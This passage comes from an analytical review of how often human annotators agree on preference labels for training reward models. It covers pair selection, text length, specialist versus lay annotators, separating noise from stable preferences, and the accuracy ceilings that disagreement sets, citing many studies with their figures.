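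Hwang and colleagues checked this by recalculating agreement for selected subsets of the six systems they had compared. Agreement was 55.3% for the two best systems and 73.1% for the best and the worst. The annotation procedure was the same, so the difference of nearly 18 points came from the choice of systems, though quality may not explain all of it because the systems also differed in design. With three systems, agreement was 57.0% for the best three and 64.1% for one good, one middling and one poor.

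The same effect may explain some of the differences between studies. Lv and colleagues compared only the two best reports for each question, on the grounds that a model learns little from obvious pairs. Jin and colleagues started with answers from 65 language models, the largest of which had over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest. To get varied candidates, they grouped the answers to each question by similarity and took one from each group. Their three annotators agreed 77% to 80% of the time, even though they could call ties. Lv and colleagues' experts may have agreed less because the texts were longer, but comparing two strong reports would also have lowered agreement.

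A person's agreement with their own earlier choices follows the same pattern. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their first choices. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. There were only 75 repeated comparisons, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is what the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

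A dataset's average agreement therefore depends partly on which pairs its makers chose. Close pairs may be more useful for training a reward model, but a dataset full of them will show low agreement even if its annotators are excellent. So raw agreement is a limited guide to the accuracy a reward model could reach.

### What happens when a benchmark drops the disputed pairs?

Many benchmarks keep only the pairs on which several judgements agree, as Huang and colleagues did for legal tasks. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each task, and fixed rules or a language model scored the answers against it. A pair qualified if the better answer scored at least 10% higher than the other and ranked in the top half. A person then checked each qualifying pair against the rubric, and Huang and colleagues kept the pair only if that person agreed with the automatic score. In a second check, people judged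 5% of the remaining 1,331 pairs without seeing the earlier labels, and agreement was 79.2%.

Selection alone can produce a figure like that. In the earlier example of 40 obvious pairs and 60 coin tosses, two annotators agreed on 70 pairs. If a benchmark keeps only those 70, it has all 40 obvious pairs and 30 coin tosses. Two new annotators will agree on the 40 and on about 15 of the 30, so agreement rises from 70% to 79% even though the annotators are no better at judging. If the benchmark keeps only pairs on which three annotators all agreed, the new annotators agree on 86%.

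The benchmark has good reason to filter out close pairs, because a test of reward models needs labels that are probably right. But its agreement figure describes only the pairs that passed the filter. A developer who collects fresh preferences on legal texts should expect lower agreement, because real requests also produce close pairs.

The rubric may matter as much as the filter. It lists the criteria a good answer has to meet, and the annotators in this project checked answers against them. Without a rubric, someone judging a defence pleading has to decide how much weight to give the reasoning relative to the formatting, and may well decide differently from a colleague.

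In the same data, agreement was highest on the longest outputs. It was 96% for legal writing, such as indictments and defence pleadings, but only 65% for the analysis of facts and evidence. But the second check covered about 67 pairs across five kinds of task, so each figure is based on very few pairs.

### Length on its own

A better-known counterexample to the idea that agreement falls with length comes from Xu and colleagues. They hired experts in seven fields to compare answers, either two written by people or one by a person and one by GPT-3. Each question took the experts 15 to 30 minutes. Agreement was lowest in economics, with a kappa of 0.40, and highest in history, with 0.65. History also had the longest answers, and the human-written ones averaged 356 words in the comparisons with GPT-3. (The study calls these answers long-form, but they are well short of a thousand words.)

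History also had the largest gap in length between human and model answers, and experts preferred the human answer about three times in four, so the better answer may have been easier to spot. There were only 20 history questions and three experts. The result shows that longer answers don't always come with less agreement, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length.

The experts in this study also explained their choices, which gives some idea of why they disagreed. Xu and colleagues analysed 50 of these explanations alongside 50 from non-specialists who had judged answers for an earlier OpenAI project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the non-specialists 20 times. The experts also treated completeness as decisive twice as often, while the non-specialists more often chose an answer for being concise or specific. Both groups most often gave ease of understanding as the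 deciding reason. The two groups judged different questions, so the comparison is rough. Xu and colleagues concluded that experts disagree largely because they weigh the same qualities differently. Some disagreement could also arise because one reader notices a flaw that another misses. One expert noted that two answers about baldness both left out genetics, and a reader who didn't know about that omission couldn't have counted it against either.

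Comparing shorter and longer outputs within one task avoids some of these problems. Two studies do this, but both compare people with language models rather than with other people. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) tests answers to questions about computer code. Scores from a panel of people and a panel of language models had a correlation of 0.98 for answers of up to 300 words and 0.92 for longer ones. Chen and colleagues sorted the outputs in each of six datasets by length and measured how often four strong LLM judges matched human experts or, in one dataset, a known correct answer. The judges did worse on longer outputs in three datasets, including one of research reports and one of scientific surveys. In creative writing they did no worse, and some did better. This suggests that human labels don't become much noisier with length in every kind of writing, since noisier labels should have lowered the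 match there too. The declines in the three datasets don't show that people agree less on longer outputs, because the judges themselves have trouble with long texts.

None of these studies varies length while holding the task and the quality gap fixed, and a search of papers published since June 2025 found no study that does.

Yang and colleagues tested how length affects which legal document lawyers prefer, not how often lawyers agree. In their data, the better documents were usually longer. They generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the better ones, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. Lawyers had originally preferred the better document about 67% of the time, or 17 points above chance. Yang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of this advantage was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being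 shorter hurts it. They point out that this needn't be a bias, because a thorough legal analysis often has to be longer.

The experiment varied which document was longer, not how long both were. It still matters for interpreting agreement, because annotators who all prefer the longer text will agree with each other even if they notice nothing else about it. The lawyers spent a median of 1.9 minutes on each comparison, enough time to read about 460 words. If people rely more on visible features such as length and layout when texts are too long to read closely, agreement could hold steady while the judgements get worse.

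An experiment could test this by adding the same contradiction to one of two equally good 500-word reports and to one of two equally good 5,000-word reports. Suppose, as before, that the contradiction lowers a report's score by two points for anyone who notices it. If every annotator notices it in the short report, two annotators will agree 79% of the time. If only a quarter notice it in the long report and the rest choose at random, agreement drops to 52%, even though annotators mind contradictions as much as before. If agreement on the long reports returned to 79% once everyone knew about the contradiction, that would show that length had made the flaw harder to notice without changing how much it mattered to them.

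## Do specialists agree more than other readers?

There are reasonable arguments that specialists should agree more than other readers and that they should agree less. The argument for more agreement is that specialists notice mistakes other readers miss, and people who miss a decisive flaw are partly guessing. In the earlier example of a contradiction in a long report, two annotators agreed 52% of the time when a quarter of all annotators noticed the contradiction and 79% of the time when everyone did.

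But specialists also have standards that other readers lack, and those standards can differ from one specialist to another. Suppose lay readers compare two reports on a new kind of battery, and 80% of them choose the better-written one. Two lay readers will then agree 68% of the time. Specialists see that the better-written report leaves out a competing design and that the other cites weak studies. If half of them mind the omission more and half mind the weak studies more, two specialists will agree only 50% of the time, even though they understand both reports better. Expertise can help readers notice flaws while making them disagree more about which flaws matter most, and an agreement rate measures only the net effect.

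### Specialists and lay readers on the same texts

The clearest evidence that training raises agreement comes from short texts. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot's replies to distressed Reddit users. Two annotators from a university counselling programme and 94 members of the public looked for the same behaviours in the replies, including soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's version of events. The two trained annotators reached a kappa, in a form that gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. A comparable statistic for two members of the public was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08.

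Lay raters mainly struggled to notice when the chatbot endorsed a user's views. By majority vote of about three raters, they found only 18 of the 30 endorsements that both trained annotators had marked, although the questionnaire asked about endorsement directly. The chatbot endorsed users' views more often when told to act as a friend than when told to act as a therapist, yet lay raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful. A reward model trained on such helpfulness ratings would learn little about endorsement. However, the trained annotators' results come from only two people and 60 replies, and the two may agree partly because they had similar training.

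In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts and a larger group of online workers rated 200 short conversations on 21 questions in total. The experts agreed more with each other (median kappa 0.58) than with the workers (0.33). In one set of conversations, at least one worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the cases where the experts saw someone's feelings being dismissed, while no two experts disagreed in that way.

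Even the experts agreed well on only some questions. Their kappa was about 0.76 on whether a reply explored the other person's experience, which usually means asking a question that any reader can see. It was 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of that experience, which a reader has to infer.

For some of the conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of the qualities rated, the online workers' ratings were closer to the support-seekers' than the experts' were (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the workers and the support-seekers were both just generous with their scores. Still, specialists can agree with one another about a text and disagree with the person it was written for, so a developer who hires specialists is also choosing whose preferences to learn.

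### Does deeper expertise change the verdict?

Hwang and colleagues compared two levels of expertise on full research reports. Four of their five annotators had PhDs and one had a master's degree; four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. The 55.0% agreement between experts comes from the main experiment, in which the annotators received computer science questions at random and took 45 to 50 minutes to rank each set of three reports. The 200 questions gave 600 pairs of reports.

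An LLM judge also scored each report on four criteria. Relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question, and coverage is the share of necessary points that the report includes. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany, and citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations. The overall score is the average of the four.

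Two smaller experiments then varied the annotators' expertise. In the near-expert version, the four computer scientists each judged reports on five existing questions close to their own field. In the deep-expert version, each of the five annotators wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. This time they rated the reports on each criterion before ranking them, which took about 90 minutes for a set of three reports.

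The LLM judge's overall score agreed with the near-experts' rankings on 65.0% of pairs and with the deep experts' rankings on 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge is a better substitute for a general researcher than for a true specialist. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The 7.7-point gap, based on 60 and 75 pairs, is smaller than its standard error of about 8.4 points, so chance could easily produce it. The two versions also used different questions, and the second had an extra annotator and replaced one of the report-writing systems.

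The main experiment doesn't fit a simple pattern either. The match with the LLM judge was lowest, at 51.6%, when annotators got random questions, but it should have been highest there if it fell steadily as expertise deepened. One possible reason is that those annotators hadn't rated the four criteria first, a step that might have drawn their rankings closer to the LLM judge's score.

Only one expert judged each question in the two smaller experiments, so they measure agreement between an expert and an LLM judge. They can't show whether deep experts agree with one another more or less than near-experts do.

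### One criterion at a time

The annotators gave ratings as well as rankings, so each of the LLM judge's scores can be compared with both. The table shows how often the judge and the annotators picked the same winner or both found a tie. Guessing would match the annotators about a third of the time if the three results (first output wins, second output wins, tie) were equally common.

| LLM judge's score | Near-experts' ranking | Near-experts' rating of the same thing | Deep experts' ranking | Deep experts' rating of the same thing |
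| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall (average of the four) | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

Asking experts directly about coverage, rather than relying on their rankings, raised their match with the LLM judge from about 25% to about 60%. The rankings depended mostly on other things, so the lower figure was not good evidence that the judge measured coverage badly. Asking directly also raised the match on relevance, but made almost no difference for citation precision.

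Having experts rate four criteria separately barely brought them closer to the LLM judge on which report was better. The average of an expert's four ratings matched the judge's overall score less than two points better than the expert's plain ranking did. Separate ratings are still useful for finding out which criterion a judge measures badly.

The experts and the LLM judge disagreed about citations partly because they checked different ones. Each expert picked five to eight central claims per report, and the LLM judge made its own selection. In a follow-up, 15 researchers assessed 80 claims that the LLM judge had also assessed. They agreed with it 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. When they disagreed, the LLM judge was usually more lenient. Two equally knowledgeable people with identical standards could also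 disagree about a long report because they checked different claims, since neither has time to check them all.

The ratings also roughly show how each expert weighted the criteria. One expert's rankings followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. Hwang and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from experts' different ideas of a good answer, and Xu and colleagues concluded the same about shorter answers. But each expert ranked at most 30 pairs in these two experiments, so some of the apparent differences in weighting are probably noise.

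### Doctors and other professionals

Two studies from 2024 found low agreement among specialists even on short answers. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (Hosseini, Sin and colleagues, 2024), doctors compared answers to health questions from the public. The answers were at most three sentences long, despite the paper's title. Two doctors judged each pair and could choose either answer, call a tie, or call both equally bad. Depending on the batch, they agreed on which answer was more correct in 36% to 49% of pairs, compared with 25% to 42% if they had guessed. In the last batch, they agreed on which answer was more helpful in 20% of pairs, compared with 19% if they had guessed.

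These figures make the doctors' medical opinions look further apart than they were. The doctors chose opposite answers in only 10% to 13% of their disagreements. Usually, one picked a winner and the other didn't. They also used the four options in different proportions. Two people who use four options in the same proportions would agree by chance at least 25% of the time, but for one criterion in the last batch, the doctors' expected chance agreement was 11%. Doctors with the same knowledge and priorities could still disagree this way if one calls a tie unless the difference is large. The doctors specialised in radiology and pathology, so many of the questions were probably outside their fields.

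Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) recruited three experts in each of seven fields to compare two answers of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4, and to mark the errors. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.36, and ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. Physicists share a lot of knowledge, so their low agreement suggests that shared knowledge isn't what matters most. However, these values come from only about 15 questions per field, and Xu and colleagues found a kappa of 0.50 for physics in a similar task. The experts also needed only an undergraduate degree in their field.

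HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, provides far more data. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each about whether a response met one written criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and random answers at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is roughly 0.36. OpenAI reported agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, and the same range between physicians and an automatic grader.

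The test closest to long professional work is another from OpenAI, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built from the work of 44 occupations. A typical task takes a professional several hours. Graders from the same occupation compared AI-made work with a human professional's, and a comparison took over an hour on average. Each grader's verdict $H$ counts as 1 if the AI's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's was better, and agreement between two graders is the average of

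$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

The agreement measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. Two graders who use the options in the same proportions would score at least 50% by guessing, so the professionals' chance-corrected agreement is at most about 0.42. The contractors who judged everyday requests for InstructGPT reached about 0.45. The professionals had a harder job, but even with their expertise and an hour per comparison, they agreed no more than the contractors did.

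### Which disagreements would more expertise cure?

If one person changes their mind on learning what the other knows, more expertise should resolve their disagreement. Hwang and colleagues came close to testing this with 151 passages on which an expert and the LLM judge had disagreed about relevance. They showed the expert the judge's reasoning where it was available, and the expert could keep their answer, switch, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts kept their answers about equally often, 15% to 17% of the time. But near-experts switched significantly more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

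This suggests that some of the near-experts' disagreements came from missing knowledge, which the explanation supplied. Deep experts already had that knowledge, so they mostly disagreed about what counts as relevant. The test is limited because people who know less about a subject are also easier to persuade of something false, and nobody established which answers were right.

Studies of other professional work found a similar pattern. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), graders' rubric scores for financial models had a correlation of 0.986. When graders differed from the lead expert, it was usually over whether someone else could check and maintain the model, and rarely over whether the numbers were correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists assessed 908 comments from reviews of papers in Nature journals. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a comment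 was correct and whether it had enough evidence, but only moderately on how significant it was. However, the statistic behind "almost perfect" was much higher than Cohen's kappa, which drops sharply when most comments receive the same label, as they did here.

Specialists don't always agree on questions of fact either. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts judged whether scientific answers stated particular claims, and their agreement was only 0.53 (alpha). *ClinConsensus* (2026) suggests a likely reason. Physicians often split over responses that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. One physician gives credit for what the response implies, while another wants it spelled out. More medical training wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both already know when the patient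 should seek care.

Physicians disagree more when a request lacks information they need. Borgohain and Mariathas used labels that other physicians had given to HealthBench conversations. Disagreement was 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where medicine has no settled answer, but 28.0% where the user had left out context or asked an ambiguous question. Physicians apparently agree quite well on how to handle real medical uncertainty, but less on what a chatbot should do when a patient hasn't told it enough. In those cases, a more detailed request would help more than a more senior physician. However, this difference accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

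Differences in overall leniency explain just 2.4% of the variation in the physicians' labels, so the panel isn't divided into strict and lenient physicians. They may still have different standards, because a physician who values caution over brevity will be harsher on some responses and kinder to others, and these differences can cancel out in the average.

Expertise is most likely to help with disagreements about whether a claim is true, whether a source supports it, or whether an important point is missing. We shouldn't expect it to settle how significant a point is, whether coverage matters more than citations, or how small a difference counts as a tie. Those depend on standards, and a developer can make specialists agree on them by issuing instructions, as Lv and colleagues did when they told experts which qualities to put first. Detailed scoring rules may partly explain why three experts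 in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) agreed on 89.4% of their judgements of financial models (kappa 0.85). But the labels then reflect the priorities of whoever wrote the rules. A developer can also produce agreement unintentionally by recruiting specialists with similar backgrounds. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a survey of agreement statistics, warns that such groups can agree closely because they share the same biases.

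## How much of the disagreement is noise, and what ceiling does it set?

Two annotators can prefer different outputs for three reasons. One may have misread a sentence or lost concentration, and would choose differently on another day. The outputs may be so nearly equal that both annotators are effectively choosing at random. Or the annotators may have stable differences in preference, so that each would make the same choice again next week. Collecting more labels averages out mistakes and random choices. When the difference is stable, more labels only give a more precise estimate of how many people prefer each output, and a developer still has to decide whose preference to follow.

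The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. But the two look the same in a preference pair.

### Which data can separate the reasons?

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that ordinary preference data can't show how much of the disagreement is noise. Suppose a thousand people each compare the same two reports once and split evenly. Perhaps everyone is wavering, perhaps half firmly prefer one report and half the other, or perhaps nobody has a preference but they had to choose. All three situations produce the same labels, however many people take part.

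Asking the same people again gets further. Let $q$ be one person's chance of choosing the first report, which varies from person to person. Then for any pair,

$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = 2\,\text{Var}(q)$$

where each $D$ is the chance that two labels disagree. Only stable differences between people make this gap larger than zero. For example, two experts in the study of research reports by Lv and colleagues disagreed on 28.6% of pairs. If an expert who judged a pair twice reversed their choice 20% of the time, stable differences would account for 8.6 points of the disagreement, and slips and near-equal outputs for the other 20.

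Repeated labels alone don't show whether an annotator slipped or found the outputs nearly equal, since both make people inconsistent. To distinguish them, Saravanan and colleagues propose letting annotators decline to choose, which directly shows how often they have no preference. In simulations, only repeats combined with a no-preference option reliably identified the reason for a split. Their guarantee for diagnosing a single pair can require thousands of repeated labels, but estimating the average over a dataset takes much less labeling. Repeating 1,000 of the report comparisons, at 10 to 15 minutes each, would take about 200 hours and measure experts' consistency to within two or three percentage points.

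The repeat judgments discussed here are of shorter texts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged pairs of chatbot answers again after three days preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. They had preferred one answer in every pair the first time, so in the other 32% they either reversed their choice or switched to "about the same". If the experts on research reports were this inconsistent, slips and near-equal outputs could explain all of their disagreement. The experts may well have been more consistent, since they passed a qualification test and followed detailed instructions, but we can't tell from one label per expert.

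*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which studied a related judgement, suggests more stable differences between annotators. People rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again after a long delay, their new ratings stayed within one point of the old ones. Agreement between annotators was weak, with an alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity. However, there were only 24 repeats, and part of the contrast comes from using different measures, because ratings chosen at random would fall within one point of each other 52% of the time.

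Consistency is also useful for checking annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares monitoring annotators against an expert's labels with monitoring them against their own earlier labels, and finds that self-comparison usually works better, especially when people are close to evenly split. An annotator who disagrees with the expert may just have different tastes. But self-comparison can't catch a mistake that someone makes every time. A reader who misses the same contradiction twice looks perfectly reliable, and under the formula above, the resulting disagreement with more careful readers counts as a stable difference. Repeated labels can therefore separate noise from stable differences, but they can't show whether those differences come from how readers weigh qualities or from how well they detect flaws.

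### Do people's explanations settle it?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to find the reasons by reading contested pairs. They used two datasets of chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Each contested pair could have several causes:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
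| --- | --- | --- |
| How much detail an answer gives | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes, which is plausible, but their method can't establish it. They looked for reasons two people might reasonably differ, such as length or formatting. Almost any two answers differ in those ways, so finding such a reason doesn't show that either person would make the same choice again. They also left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, where random choices should be most common. Their result is therefore better evidence of what divides people who have clear preferences than of how much disagreement is noise.

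Annotators can also end up justifying an answer they rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, they were secretly shown the rejected answer when asked to explain, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

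People may fail to notice a swap because they have forgotten the wording, and many might still have picked the same answer if they had seen both again. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how many labels are arbitrary. But the experiment does give a reason to doubt that a fluent explanation shows a firm preference.

### How accurate could a predictor be?

Disagreement among annotators, whatever its cause, sets a ceiling on the accuracy any predictor could reach on the labels. We can bound this ceiling from the agreement rate if we ignore ties and assume that each label comes from a random annotator.

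For a given pair of outputs, let $p$ be the share of labels that would favour the first. Two annotators both choose the first output with probability $p^2$ and both choose the second with probability $(1-p)^2$. The agreement rate of a dataset is the average over all its pairs:

$$a = E\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right]$$

The best possible predictor always picks the more popular output. It matches one randomly drawn label with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, so the ceiling is

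$$c = E\left[\max(p, 1-p)\right]$$

To relate the two, write $m$ for the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. On a single pair, the predictor's chance of being right exceeds the chance that two annotators agree by

$$m - \left[m^2 + (1-m)^2\right] = (1-m)(2m-1)$$

which is never negative, because $m$ lies between 0.5 and 1. The ceiling therefore can't be lower than the agreement rate.

For the upper limit, let $x$ be the agreement on a single pair. Solving $x = m^2 + (1-m)^2$ gives $m = (1 + \sqrt{2x-1})/2$. This curve bends downwards, so the average of $m$ over many pairs is at most the value of the curve at the average agreement. Together,

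$$a \le c \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With the 71.4% agreement on research reports, the ceiling is between 71.4% and 82.7%.

Test sets often use the majority vote of three annotators instead of a single label, and the popular output wins that vote with probability $3m^2 - 2m^3$. By the same argument, the ceiling against a three-person majority is between 71.4% and about 92%. It can be higher than the ceiling against one label because voting removes some of the noise.

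The lower end of the range corresponds to people all agreeing on 42.8% of pairs and splitting evenly on the rest. The upper end corresponds to people splitting 82.7% to 17.3% on every pair.

| | Unanimous pairs and coin tosses | The same split on every pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two annotators agree | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Three annotators all agree | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Four annotators split two against two | 21.5% | 12.3% |
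| Ceiling against one label | 71.4% | 82.7% |
| Ceiling against a three-person majority | 71.4% | 92.1% |

If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the score differences between reports follow a bell curve centred on zero, 71.4% agreement between two people implies that the best possible predictor would match one person's label about 79% of the time and a three-person majority about 85% of the time.

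### Agreement is not the upper bound

The agreement rate between annotators is the lowest value that the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy could have. Two annotators can disagree because either one slipped or has unusual tastes, whereas a predictor that always picks the more popular output adds neither source of disagreement. Lv and colleagues therefore make a common mistake when they describe their 71.4% agreement rate as "a practical upper bound for any preference-driven model trained on these labels".

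The mistake makes the room for improvement look smaller. The best model in that study matched the experts' majority vote 65.7% of the time. Lv and colleagues infer that it had closed most of the gap to the human ceiling and that its remaining errors largely reflect ambiguous pairs. The model would be under six points short of a 71.4% ceiling, but 19 points short of the bell-curve estimate of 85% and 26 points short of the top of the range. Their inference holds only if, for nearly every pair, experts either all agree or are equally likely to choose either output.

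A model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, because random errors in training labels partly cancel out. Errors in the test labels still lower its measured accuracy, however good the model is. When Wu flipped 10% of the training labels at random, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Errors that annotators share, such as missing the same false claim, don't cancel out, and the model that best predicts the labels reproduces them.

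A ceiling on predicting labels is therefore different from a limit on judging quality. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) considers questions whose true answers exist but are unrecorded, and uses agreement between annotators to calculate an upper bound on their average accuracy. If their correct answers are positively correlated, 71.4% agreement in a large pool means that their average accuracy is at most about 84.5%. A model could in principle be more accurate. But the result assumes that every pair has a right answer, which is more reasonable when annotators judge whether a citation supports a claim than when they judge which report is better overall.

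### Why three labels per pair aren't enough

The study of research reports has three labels per pair, which might seem enough to find out where in the range the ceiling lies. If many pairs were coin tosses, one would expect fewer unanimous verdicts. But the rate of unanimous verdicts follows directly from the agreement rate. Three annotators who all agree contribute three matching pairs of labels out of three, and a two-to-one split contributes one out of three. The share of unanimous verdicts must therefore be

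$$u = \frac{3a - 1}{2}$$

whatever the mix of clear and close pairs. For 71.4% agreement this gives 57.1%. (The reported figure is 57.8%, and a few pairs with more than three labels might explain the difference.) The unanimity figure adds no information about the ceiling.

A fourth label per pair helps distinguish the two ends of the range because it makes even splits possible. As the table shows, these would occur in 21.5% of pairs at the lower extreme and 12.3% at the upper. The difference would be clearer with 25 labels per pair, where the lower extreme would produce a mixture of 25–0 verdicts and splits near 13–12, while the upper extreme would produce splits near 21–4 throughout.

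Estimating the ceiling from the larger side's share of the labels gives too high a figure when there are few labels. If each label were a coin toss, the correct ceiling would be 50%, but the larger side would average 75% of the labels with three labels and 58% with 25. Research on emotion labels has the same problem. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reports that the range of possible ceilings depends strongly on the number of annotators, and is about 5 points wide for one dataset and 10 points for a more sparsely labelled one.

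### What 25 labels per pair look like

Infinity-Chat, a collection of requests with no single right answer, such as asking for a metaphor about time, has the most preference labels per pair of responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 50 requests, took ten pairs of responses to each, and had 25 people judge every pair. The 12,500 labels record which response each person preferred and whether the preference was strong or weak.

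Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone picks the same option and highest when people spread evenly over all the options. The values cluster towards the high end, so substantial disagreement was common. But they vary widely, from pairs where people spread almost evenly over every option to pairs where most people chose the same one. At least for requests like these, this variation counts against the upper extreme in the table, where every pair has the same split.

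Entropy doesn't give the ceiling because it also rises when people agree on which response is better but differ on how strongly they prefer it. If 13 people strongly prefer the first response and 12 weakly prefer it, the entropy is substantial, but a predictor could match all 25 on which response is better. A second measure in the study estimates each pair's ceiling, if a coin toss settles each tie. It is the number of people who preferred the more popular response plus half the ties, divided by the number of annotators. Jiang and colleagues used it to find the most contested pairs, but averaging it over all 500 pairs would estimate the dataset's ceiling, apart from the small upward bias described above.

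They also found that reward models, LLM judges and other language models matched average human ratings less well on contested pairs and on pairs of similar quality. Some of this drop is unavoidable. When the true differences in average rating are small, even a good judge's scores will correlate less with them, because random variation makes up more of the total variation.

The requests in Infinity-Chat were at most 200 characters long, and many asked for short creative pieces. Research reports may have more clear-cut pairs, since one report can be plainly less accurate or complete than another. They may have fewer if readers can't find those flaws. To find out, someone would need to collect 25 labels per pair on reports. At 12.5 minutes per judgement, doing this for 100 pairs would take about 520 hours, or about 15% of the roughly 3,500 hours that the existing three labels on each of 5,651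 pairs would have taken at the same rate.

### Groups that pooled comparisons hide

Many labels per pair still don't show whether the same people take the same side each time. Hidden context is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator is or what they need the text for. Saravanan and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), among others, with showing that hidden context can systematically change what a reward model learns.

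Pairwise comparisons can hide how readers disagree. Suppose people compare three reports, A, B and C. In one population, half the readers rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three reports equal scores. But B is a safe compromise in the first population, where everyone ranks it second, while half the readers in the second rank it last.

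Raheja and Pochhi review a general version of this result, which they attribute to Qin and colleagues. When annotators have different preferences, pairwise choices alone can't identify the distribution of those preferences, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. In the example, we could identify the distribution by asking each reader to rank all three reports, or by having each reader compare all three pairs and recording who made which choices. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, which preserves this information unless the rankings are later split into unconnected pairs.

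Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. This was true whether the models were trained on majority votes, which discard the minority's labels, or on every annotator's label. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer was better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones.

The ceiling derived above applies to a predictor that sees only the texts. If the disagreement comes from stable groups, a predictor that also knows the reader could exceed it. Suppose 17.3% of readers always prefer the less popular report and everyone is perfectly consistent. A separate reward model for each person could then reach 100% accuracy, while a shared one could reach at most 82.7%. If the same split came from random mistakes, knowing the reader wouldn't help.

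### What happens when developers remove ambiguous pairs?

In the largest test of removing unclear preferences, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million to train a family of reward models. Language models first marked each pair in an initial pool as objective or subjective and estimated how controversial it was. Human annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair for which they couldn't determine a winner. In some discarded pairs, the user had asked a vague question and both answers requested clarification in slightly different words.

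Curation mattered more than quantity. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced almost no improvement, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Liu and colleagues also noticed that reward models trained on a mix of pairs expressing opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting, and that stating in advance which preference each pair expressed helped prevent this. They describe both observations as under-studied and give no figures for them.

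Much of the benefit seems to come from helping annotators detect problems in the answers rather than from removing differences in taste. In one comparison, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had written guidance on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and language models to check the answers.

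A second comparison points the same way. Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs by several methods and measured agreement with the original labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
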